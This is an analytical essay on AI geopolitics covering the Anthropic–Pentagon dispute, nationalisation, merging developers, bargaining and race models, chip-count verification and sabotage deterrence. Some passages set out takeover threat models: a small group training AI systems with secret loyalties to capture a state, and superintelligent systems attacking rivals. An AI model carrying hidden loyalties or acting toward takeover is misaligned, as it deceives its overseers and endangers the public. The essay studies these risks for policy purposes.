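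The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent test of how a conflict between an AI company and its government might go. Anthropic refused to drop its objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that this was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a second legal rule, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems and bar them from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

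The government could punish Anthropic, but it did not stop the company from growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, mostly while it was in conflict with the Pentagon. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. A government that relies on a company's AI during a war cannot easily shut that company down, and in Davidson's scenario the company encourages this kind of dependence.

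The US government could also become a part-owner of AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that the president named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible investments. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give 5% of their shares to American sovereign funds. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control.

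Full nationalisation would prevent a company from becoming the only power, but it would hand the company's lead to the state. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against such control, saying that people have demanded it for every major new technology, always with the same arguments.

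All of these powers depend on officials acting in time. Segal argues that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared. This is less of a worry in China, where he has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the companies. An independent Chinese company is therefore unlikely to become the only power.

### How a small group could take over a state

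A group that seized control of the United States would gain a quarter of world output and most of the world's AI compute without building any of it. This could make a coup more attractive than trying to outgrow everyone else. The group might be a company's leaders, or a president and a few loyal officials, or a mix of the two.

Coups usually need many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to keep the country running, so they can hinder a coup by refusing. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only a few people, such refusals would matter much less. Segal adds that companies with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, gain political influence or invent new weapons.

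The group could prepare by having developers train AI systems with secret loyalties, so that the systems serve particular people while appearing to serve everyone. A government that then used those systems in its army and ministries would itself be installing the group's agents. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competition between developers makes this harder, because rivals have the skill to find secret loyalties and a reason to expose them.

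This threat is still theoretical. It would require AI that can reliably replace large numbers of officials and soldiers, and a state that has already given it those jobs. But the group would not need machines that double every month, so this route to power looks more plausible than Davidson's purely economic one. Capturing one state would not be enough for a unipolar outcome, since that state would still face all the others. A large enough intelligence explosion could remove that limit too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

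*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It urges governments to make these arrangements before the explosion begins.

### Should Western developers merge into one project?

Some proposals would combine the leading developers in the United States and allied countries into one project. The five developers in the table had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so with all of their compute, that project would have had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone.

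Western companies have a reason to neglect safety while they race each other, and supporters expect a merger to end that race. Combined compute could also extend the lead over China, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from spies and more government help protecting them.

China could also merge its own developers. If it put two-thirds of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate into one project, that project would have about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had. This is a good reason for the United States to keep the option of a merger.

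Forethought doubts most of the supposed benefits of a merger. Merging American developers might prompt China to merge its own, or to try harder to steal the resulting model. The new project could be slow and bureaucratic, and without competitors it might innovate less. Regulation could reduce dangerous racing between separate companies. Those companies also have some reason to compete on safety and to examine one another's models. The government could provide security for several projects if it chose to.

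The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival to expose its abuses or offer customers an alternative, and it would probably work closely with the president. That would make a coup easier. Rules could limit what the project was allowed to do, but it might ignore them once it had the most powerful AI in the world. Forethought concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

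Rising training costs might force developers to combine even if none of them wanted to. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If the total revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two companies can split the revenue and both profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

Some options lie between a single project and an unregulated race. A single public project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep developing AI, but need a central body's approval for any training run likely to produce much more capable AI.

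Governments could also limit how far ahead the leader gets. Forethought suggests requiring the leading company to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute for training has recently grown more than tenfold a year, so rivals could buy a model less than a year behind. If progress became ten times faster, the gap would shrink to about five weeks. However, a company close to sole power would have a strong incentive to break the rule.

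## Does having few actors make a bargain easier?

A bargain between a few actors is easier to negotiate and police than one between many, but not necessarily easier to keep. If one party will soon be much stronger than the others, they can't rely much on its promises, however few parties there are. Having few competitors also reduces the pressure to cut corners in a race to build AI first, though it leaves fewer rivals who could stop a dangerous winner.

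### The case for small numbers

The number of relationships to manage grows much faster than the number of parties, because n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An agreement between the five large American developers and China's six leading AI companies would involve 55 pairs.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, can't control its own officials, or can't tell whether the others are cheating, as Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Negotiations get harder too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, only two governments had to find a way to avoid war, whereas in July 1914 many governments had to work out whose interests mattered and what those interests were before they could look for one.

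Cheating is harder to punish in a large group. In a treaty between two countries, one can punish the other for cheating by suspending its own compliance. In a treaty with twenty members, doing so also hurts the eighteen that have complied, and they may stop complying too.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups struggle to provide shared benefits because each member is tempted to free ride, leaving the others to provide them. If a slowdown in AI development made a disaster less likely, everyone would benefit, including any developer that carried on at full speed. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves a version of Olson's claim for treaties, which must be self-enforcing because no world government can compel countries to join or obey.

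In Barrett's model, each country either cooperates or doesn't. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets −c + dz, and each of the others gets bz. In one example, b and d are 3 and c is 4, so a country that cooperates loses 4 and gives 3 to every country, itself included. If five countries cooperate, each gets 11. But a country that quits while the other four keep cooperating gets 12, so only the threat of punishment can keep countries in the treaty.

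The obvious punishment is for the others to stop cooperating until the offender makes amends by cooperating alone. In a treaty between two countries, the injured country gets a payoff of 3 by punishing and only 2 by forgiving, so it will punish. With five countries, the four injured ones would each get 3 by punishing and 11 by forgiving, so they would agree to forgive. Because the offender can foresee this, the threat is no deterrent, and in this example the same is true with only three countries.

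A treaty in which everyone cooperates can last only if the number of countries, n, is at most (b + c)/d. With other values that Barrett tries, the limit is four countries in one case and 150 in another. In the case with 150, each country gives up 149 and receives 150, so it gains almost nothing. Very large groups can sustain full cooperation only where they have little to gain from it. Avoiding an AI catastrophe would be worth a great deal, so by this reasoning a treaty to prevent one might sustain cooperation among only a few countries.

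Extra penalties can raise the limit. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has nearly every country as a member, partly because it restricts trade with outsiders.

In Barrett's model, two sufficiently patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, because they play the same game repeatedly and a country that is cheated in one round can retaliate in the next. Oye points out that repetition helps only if each round doesn't change the next one much. A takeoff could easily break that condition, because a country that cheated for six months might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

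### Why two sides may still fail to agree

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts by asking what could stop two sides from finding a settlement that both prefer to war. Such a settlement should always exist, because war destroys things that both sides could have kept. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 in total. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and each country would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.5 to the first country and 0.3 to the second, so any deal that gives the first country between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both.

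One obstacle is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and determination, and has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. It can't always prove its claims, because revealing how it would win would help the other side prepare. When a side is unsure of its rival's strength, a larger offer makes peace more likely but leaves it with less, so its best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

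AI would probably make this obstacle worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As his aims became clearer to them, they grew more certain that they could not accept those aims.

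Another possible obstacle is that the prize can't be divided, since two countries can't both dominate the world. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because countries can usually offer something else in compensation. Powell argues that it is never an obstacle in its own right. The two countries in the example could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance of the prize for the first and a 0.4 chance for the second. Both would do better than by fighting, because they would have the same chances of winning without the damage of a war. The obstacle is that neither country can bind itself to accept the result, since nothing would force the loser to do so.

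### When promises are worth nothing

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one of them will later have a reason to break the deal. Suppose a country would win a war with probability 0.4 today but only 0.1 later, because its rival is growing stronger. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and will refuse any deal that offers less. That would leave the declining country at most 0.2, so it does better to attack now. Yet both would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining country 0.35 and its rival 0.65 to a war today, from which the rival can expect only 0.5. The rival would sign such a deal, but the declining country can't rely on it to keep the deal, because it would demand at least 0.8 once it had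 grown stronger.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. If the declining side's chance of winning falls from p to p − Δ, and war costs it c₁ and its rival c₂, then fighting now is worth p − c₁ and waiting is worth at most p − Δ + c₂. It fights if

Δ > c₁ + c₂

A bargain can fail when the shift in power exceeds the combined losses from war. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

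This rule assumes that the future matters almost as much as the present. If it matters less, the rising country may be able to secure peace with generous concessions before it grows. Suppose the two countries share an income of 1 in every period, war costs each of them 0.1 per period, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If fighting at once would give the declining country 0.3 per period, fighting is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 to it. If its rival instead gave it everything for one period and 0.2 in every later period, it would get 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.8, so it would still fight.

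Now suppose its chance of winning falls more slowly, from 0.4 to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. The rival could afford to give it everything for three periods, which would make waiting worth about 4.2, and peace becomes possible. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely to provoke a preventive war than a slow one that shifts power just as far. (A country that cared more about the distant future would need the change to be slower still.)

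According to Fearon, the declining side may attack even if it doesn't fear an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. If the United States seemed about to begin an intelligence explosion, China might worry less about an American invasion than about being unable to refuse American demands on trade or Taiwan.

A full-scale war between nuclear powers might be so destructive that no shift in power could justify it. If each side lost the equivalent of half of everything at stake, their combined loss would be 1, and no shift can be larger than that. But the same rule applies to less destructive attacks. If sabotaging a rival's data centres caused each side a loss of only 0.02, a shift of more than 0.04 would justify it, provided the sabotage could settle the contest as a war would.

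Fear of a rising rival helped cause the First World War. German leaders saw that Russia's army was growing and worried about what Russia would do in the Balkans once it was stronger. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the war by itself, because they hoped at first that Russia would back down.

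The model also fails to explain some wars. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that it predicts rising countries will keep the peace, since waiting would strengthen their position. Yet Germany and Japan entered the Second World War while still weak and rising.

### Surprise attacks and dangerous concessions

A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

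Suppose a country would win a war with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.4 if its rival did, and that fighting would lose each side 0.1 of what is at stake. To have no reason to strike first, the country needs at least 0.6 of the stakes from a deal and its rival needs at least 0.5. That adds up to 1.1, so no deal can satisfy both. Having few actors makes this worse, because one successful attack can end the contest for a country with a single rival but would leave a country with nine rivals still facing eight.

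Concessions can be dangerous for the same reason. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war that both clearly wanted to avoid.

AI chips resemble those islands, because whoever receives them gains strength for the next negotiation. But chips can change hands in small lots. In Fearon's analysis, this kind of problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the balance of power abruptly, so a deal that moved a few thousand chips at a time might be workable. Handing over a trained model or a secret training method is much riskier, because the giver can't divide it into small parts or take it back if the deal fails.

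A rising country can sometimes make peace possible by limiting its own growth or sharing some of it. European powers that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. In the main example, if the rising country held back so that its rival's chance of winning fell only to 0.25, the shift would be 0.15, less than the combined losses from war, and neither side would need to fight. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. Nobody has yet built such a system, and countries would first have to trust the AI enforcing their promises.

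### How unequal shares affect the terms

The disagreement point is what each side gets if they strike no bargain, and no side will accept less than that. A country with more compute can usually expect to do better without a bargain, so it can demand more in one.

The shares of GDP and compute held by the United States and China give a rough illustration. Suppose each country's chance of prevailing in a conflict is proportional to its share of their combined total, and that conflict costs each side 0.1. (Both assumptions are crude, since nuclear weapons alone could upset them.)

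| Measure of strength | American chance of prevailing | Least the US would accept | Most China would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| AI compute | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

By either measure, there are deals that both countries would prefer to a conflict. But if American leaders went by compute and Chinese leaders by GDP, the United States would demand at least 0.78 and China would concede at most 0.71, so they could not agree. Before a takeoff, nobody can know which measure will matter more, and each government has a reason to prefer the one that makes it look stronger. Even a bargain between only two parties could therefore fail because they disagree about what power consists of.

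Scholars have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power is better for peace. Some argue that equals restrain each other, others that a much stronger country doesn't need to fight because the weaker one will give in. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) shows that two effects work against each other. A weaker country is more likely to accept any given demand, but a stronger rival will demand more of it.

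In that model, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, whether or not power is equal. Suppose the stronger country now gets 0.6 of the benefits. If it would win a war with probability 0.65 and lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, it could expect only 0.55 from war, so it has no reason to attack. If its chance of winning rose to 0.88, it could expect 0.78, so it would want new terms. The balance of power alone can't show who is dissatisfied, which may help explain why statistical studies of past wars disagree. Some find equal power more peaceful, some find unequal power more peaceful, and some find no difference.

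Powell's model covers two countries whose strength doesn't change. In a takeoff, strength could change within months, while borders, trade rules and treaties usually take years to renegotiate, so even a fair bargain might soon be out of date. A bargain would be more likely to last if it included a rule for adjusting the terms as the balance of power changed, though the commitment problem would also apply to that rule.

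A third or fourth strong country could also make it harder for the leader to break the agreement. Some theorists expect larger numbers of states to keep the peace because they can form more coalitions against any state that tries to dominate. With only two powers, if one breaks the agreement, the other has no strong ally to turn to.

### The race to build AI first

If the competitors can't strike a bargain, they may race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and can speed up by neglecting safety.

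Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

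Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are likely to do. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the level they all settle on is

s = μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams, and s can't exceed 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety, and so does doubling the enmity.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution (μ = 2).

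| What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In these cases, fewer teams are much safer, which supports the case for small numbers. But enmity also matters. If teams know everyone's capabilities, halving enmity cuts the risk with five teams from 67% to 45%, close to the 42% for two bitter enemies. Adding teams can slightly reduce the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

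Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is just ahead or just behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more takes no risk.

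This is an argument for a very unequal distribution of compute, because a developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down without losing its lead. But it might choose to seek dominance instead. The current race also looks closer than one would expect from the chip figures, since Chinese models are only months behind and American developers compete with one another, with their nearest rivals possibly in the same city.

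The model leaves out negotiation, mergers and attacks between teams, and it lets each team choose its safety level only once. It also assumes that a race is under way, though governments can start one by believing that it has already begun. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it to do so.

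Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge increases the danger, while Fearon finds that a lack of it can cause war. The effect of knowledge depends on whether the parties can bargain. Knowing each other's strength helps them find terms that both will accept if they can bargain, but otherwise they can use it to decide when to cut corners or attack. Openness about AI capabilities is therefore much safer as part of an enforceable agreement than as a substitute for one.

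### Is one power safer than several?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of actors, because they study attacks between finished AI systems instead of the race to build them. In *The Polarity Problem*, they argue that having more systems makes an attack less attractive. An attacker that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival, and any of them might attack it before it finishes. Suppose an attack on one rival succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of defeating everyone is 80% with one rival, 41% with four and 13% with nine. If all the rivals ran the same flawed software, however, a single attack might disable them all.

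They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance can be safer. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead will be more inclined to prepare a defence, because a failed defence could mean its permanent defeat. They also think heavier penalties for a failed attack, such as a loss of trade, would discourage attempts.

The example in which each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values also depends on the number of systems. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one system is friendly is 10% with one system, 19% with two, 41% with five and 90% with 22. Most of the benefit therefore requires many systems. Bargaining might be easier with only two powers, but having two instead of one would raise this probability by only nine percentage points.

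One friendly system might not be enough, either. With five systems, at least one would almost certainly be hostile, and it could do terrible damage if attack is easier than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that, according to cybersecurity research, attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, because they need to find only one flaw the defender missed. Defenders may do better when both sides invest heavily, since they can find and repair nearly all the flaws. So whether several AI powers would be safer depends partly on how much they invested in defence before anyone attacked.

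Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also hope that humans could gain influence by joining a coalition of AI systems, as small countries do in international politics. Small countries have votes, territory or soldiers to offer, but it's less clear what humans could offer superintelligent systems that didn't already care about them.

Bargains between the systems might fail for the reasons Fearon gives. A weaker AI gains little from making concessions if the stronger one can accept them and then attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore assume that their AI systems don't bargain, though they accept that large gains from trade could change this. If advanced AI made binding promises possible, having several powers would look considerably safer.

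They raise another objection to their own view. Encouraging more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous systems at all, or to find and disable them. More competitors might therefore be safer after such systems exist but more dangerous before then.

The choice between a single winner and several powers also depends on how long the danger of war lasts, because a single winner is one large gamble, while the risk of war among several powers accumulates each year. Suppose several powers have a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys humanity. If a single winner has a 10% chance of being good for humanity, the cumulative risk of war takes about 230 years to match the 90% chance of disaster. If a single winner has a 90% chance of being good, the risk of war matches the 10% chance of disaster in about ten years.

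Nobody can yet be close to 90% confident in a single winner, whether an AI system or the people who control one, so several powers are probably safer for now. But that advantage shrinks every year unless the powers reach a lasting bargain.

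## What could a US–China agreement rest on?

A US–China agreement could most easily rest on limits to AI hardware, because inspectors can count chips and find large data centres. They would have much more trouble checking what the chips are used for. By late 2026 the two governments had agreed only on talks, a channel for reporting serious incidents, and a principle that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The United States' seven-to-one lead in compute probably makes it less keen on limits and China more so.

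### What inspectors could count

A trained AI model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors can't count models the way Cold War inspectors counted missiles. Chips are easier to count because very few companies can make the best ones, and nearly all of those chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Inspectors there could record each new chip's serial number and later visit the data centre that bought it. In China, inspectors would need access to the factories of SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, and could compare the factories' reported output with the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

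Large sites also need a lot of power. A secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 210 megawatts if it were as efficient as Huawei's Horinger data centre. That much power would require high-voltage lines and rows of cooling equipment, both of which satellites can photograph.

| What inspectors could check | How | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Factory, memory and customs records | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the agreement |
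| Data centres | Satellite images and visits | Small sites, and AI chips inside ordinary data centres |
| Power use | Meters and heat images | Efficient chips, and what the chips are computing |
| Declared training runs | Repeating random parts of a run to see if the results match | Undeclared runs, and better algorithms |

Small computing sites are a serious weakness in an agreement, and better algorithms make it worse every year. Suppose a treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a run of that size takes 10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or 29 million chip-days. As algorithms have improved, the compute needed for a given performance has been falling about threefold a year. If that continues, a developer could train an equally good model two years later with about a ninth of the compute.

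| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to train the banned model | Time to train an equally good one two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 32 days |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 10.5 months |

The smallest of these sites would draw about 21 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. To keep up, negotiators would have to cut the limit to about a third of its previous level every year, and it would eventually cover computers that universities and mid-sized companies own.

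Smuggled chips would make it hard to agree on a starting point. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. This problem would shrink if the industry kept growing. If the total doubled every nine months, the chips that existed when registration began would make up an eighth of it after 27 months. But a pause would stop that growth, so the hidden chips' share of the total would not shrink.

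China would have at least as much trouble trusting an American declaration. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 14.4 million were in the United States and 2 million in China. A 5% error in the American count would be 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's total, while a 5% error in the Chinese count would be 100,000.

Even a perfect count of chips would leave the software unexamined. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that to be sure the United States had no dangerous AI, its rivals would have to believe both that the American systems they know about are harmless to them and that no secret systems exist. The first claim is hard to prove without revealing how the systems work, which would help the rivals build their own.

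### What the two countries could agree to

The simplest deal is a cap on AI development or a complete pause. Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium in 2023 and, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* recounts, wanted its members to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that countries would pause if a model had dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. A pause would also preserve China's disadvantage in chips, so it would suit China only if its leaders feared what the United States would do with its lead, or feared AI itself, more than they valued the chance to catch up.

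The two countries could instead keep developing AI but fix the ratio of their compute. To reach three to one from the end-of-2025 figures, the United States would have to switch off 8.4 million H100-equivalents, or add none while China added 2.8 million. Huawei would need more than three years to make that many at its expected 2026 rate. Any ratio much better for China than seven to one would therefore require the United States either to hold back for years or to sell China the kind of chips that US export controls restrict.

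A third idea is to share the benefits of AI without trying to narrow the leader's advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to accept because it would have no better option. But an American promise would be hardest to enforce at that point, and China would have the strongest reason to attack before it became too weak to do so.

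In a joint project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, both countries would build the most advanced AI together. Neither could then build it first unless it also ran a secret project. Sharing control would be difficult because the United States would provide 88% of the chips if both countries contributed all of theirs. The United States would be unlikely to accept only half the votes, and China would be unlikely to accept only 12%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in such a project than in a national race.

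### The naval ratios of 1922

Five countries once fixed a ratio for the most important weapon of their day, the capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser). After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets they could barely afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships.

| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
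|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

They also stopped building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and scrapped many they already had. They did this without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide.

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers read its diplomatic telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that figure. Japan accepted it in return for a promise from the United States and Britain not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. This left Japan's smaller fleet strong enough to defend its own waters.

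The terms were still generous to Japan. The American economy was roughly six times the size of Japan's, so the United States could have built a far larger fleet, but Congress did not want to pay for one.

The rivalry then moved to cruisers, which the treaty covered less strictly. It limited their size but not their number, so the signatories built more of them, as large as the rules allowed. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers more tightly, but by then many Japanese officers bitterly resented their country's lower ratio. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size. Japan and the United States were at war less than five years after the limits ended.

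A limit on chips would probably lead the US and China to compete on algorithms instead, as the Washington Naval Treaty's limit on battleships led navies to compete on cruisers. The agreement would also have to adapt much faster than that treaty, which required a country to give two years' notice before leaving. If the world's compute doubles every nine months, it grows more than sixfold in two years, and the whole contest could be over before the notice period ends.

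### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two countries can't agree on limits, they might still restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that rivals have a reason to stop a country from building superintelligence, because it would threaten them if the country kept control of it and everybody if the country lost control. They could begin by spying on the project, then have hackers or insiders secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres and power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. A government that expects this may never start the project.

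Hendrycks and colleagues therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission recommended in 2024. They think satellites would easily spot such a project and China would not wait for it to succeed. To make deterrence more stable, they suggest building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would bring which responses.

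There is some historical support for relying on threats of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier cases of sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It suggests that such threats may become the default between AI rivals, but that they are stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can disrupt it. Sabotage has not always worked for long. North Korea, which is also on the list, built nuclear weapons anyway, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, years after the cyberattacks.

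A very large prize makes deterrence harder. Suppose superintelligence would be worth V to a government, an attempt would cost it K (including any retaliation), and sabotage would stop the attempt with probability q. The government gains from trying if

(1 − q)V > K

If the prize is worth five times the cost of an attempt, sabotage has to work at least 80% of the time to deter one, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, at least 99%.

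Wildeford is sceptical of the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI points out that it depends on rivals being able to detect some stage of AI progress in time, and on superintelligence being prevented if a project is stopped at that stage. A software intelligence explosion could be hard to detect, because the data centre running it might look from outside like any other busy data centre. Even if an attacker destroyed the chips, copies of the model might survive elsewhere.

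Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make perhaps the most damaging criticism of deterrence through sabotage. AI could strengthen a project's cyberdefences and help it catch spies, which would make quiet sabotage much harder. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks, which a government could hardly ignore, even if it might tolerate a spoiled training run. They consider this kind of deterrence dangerously unstable.

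In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to their critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only make it more or less stable. That is a good reply to people who find the idea too dangerous to discuss, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work.

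MAIM would also be lopsided. Five large American developers each have hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents spread over many sites, and China would have to disrupt several of them at once. The United States would have far fewer important targets to hit in China.

### How a leader could promise restraint

The weaker side is tempted to sabotage the leader mainly because it fears what the leader will do later. Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, look for ways the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They call using AI this way "trampling".

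Complete reassurance may not be necessary. Suppose a preventive war would cost China 10 and being trampled would cost it 200, so that it prefers war if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 5%. It believes there is a 50% chance that AI can give a decisive advantage at all, a 50% chance that the United States would get one, and a 30% chance that it would then trample China. The combined chance is 7.5%, so China attacks. If American promises lowered the last figure to 15%, the combined chance would fall to 3.75% and China would wait. (All of these numbers are invented.)

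Most ordinary ways of showing good faith work badly here. An expensive gesture proves little, because an aggressive country would spend the same amount to avoid an attack until it was strong enough to dominate. A public promise works only if breaking it would hurt a government more than dominance would benefit it. If an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking a promise, it will make the promise and break it later.

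Patell and Guest give two reasons this problem is especially bad with AI. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a new president may not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. Their model does include a case in which only a restrained government would make the promise, but it requires an enormous penalty for breaking it and an aggressive government so afraid of losing an unused lead that it would rather fight at once.

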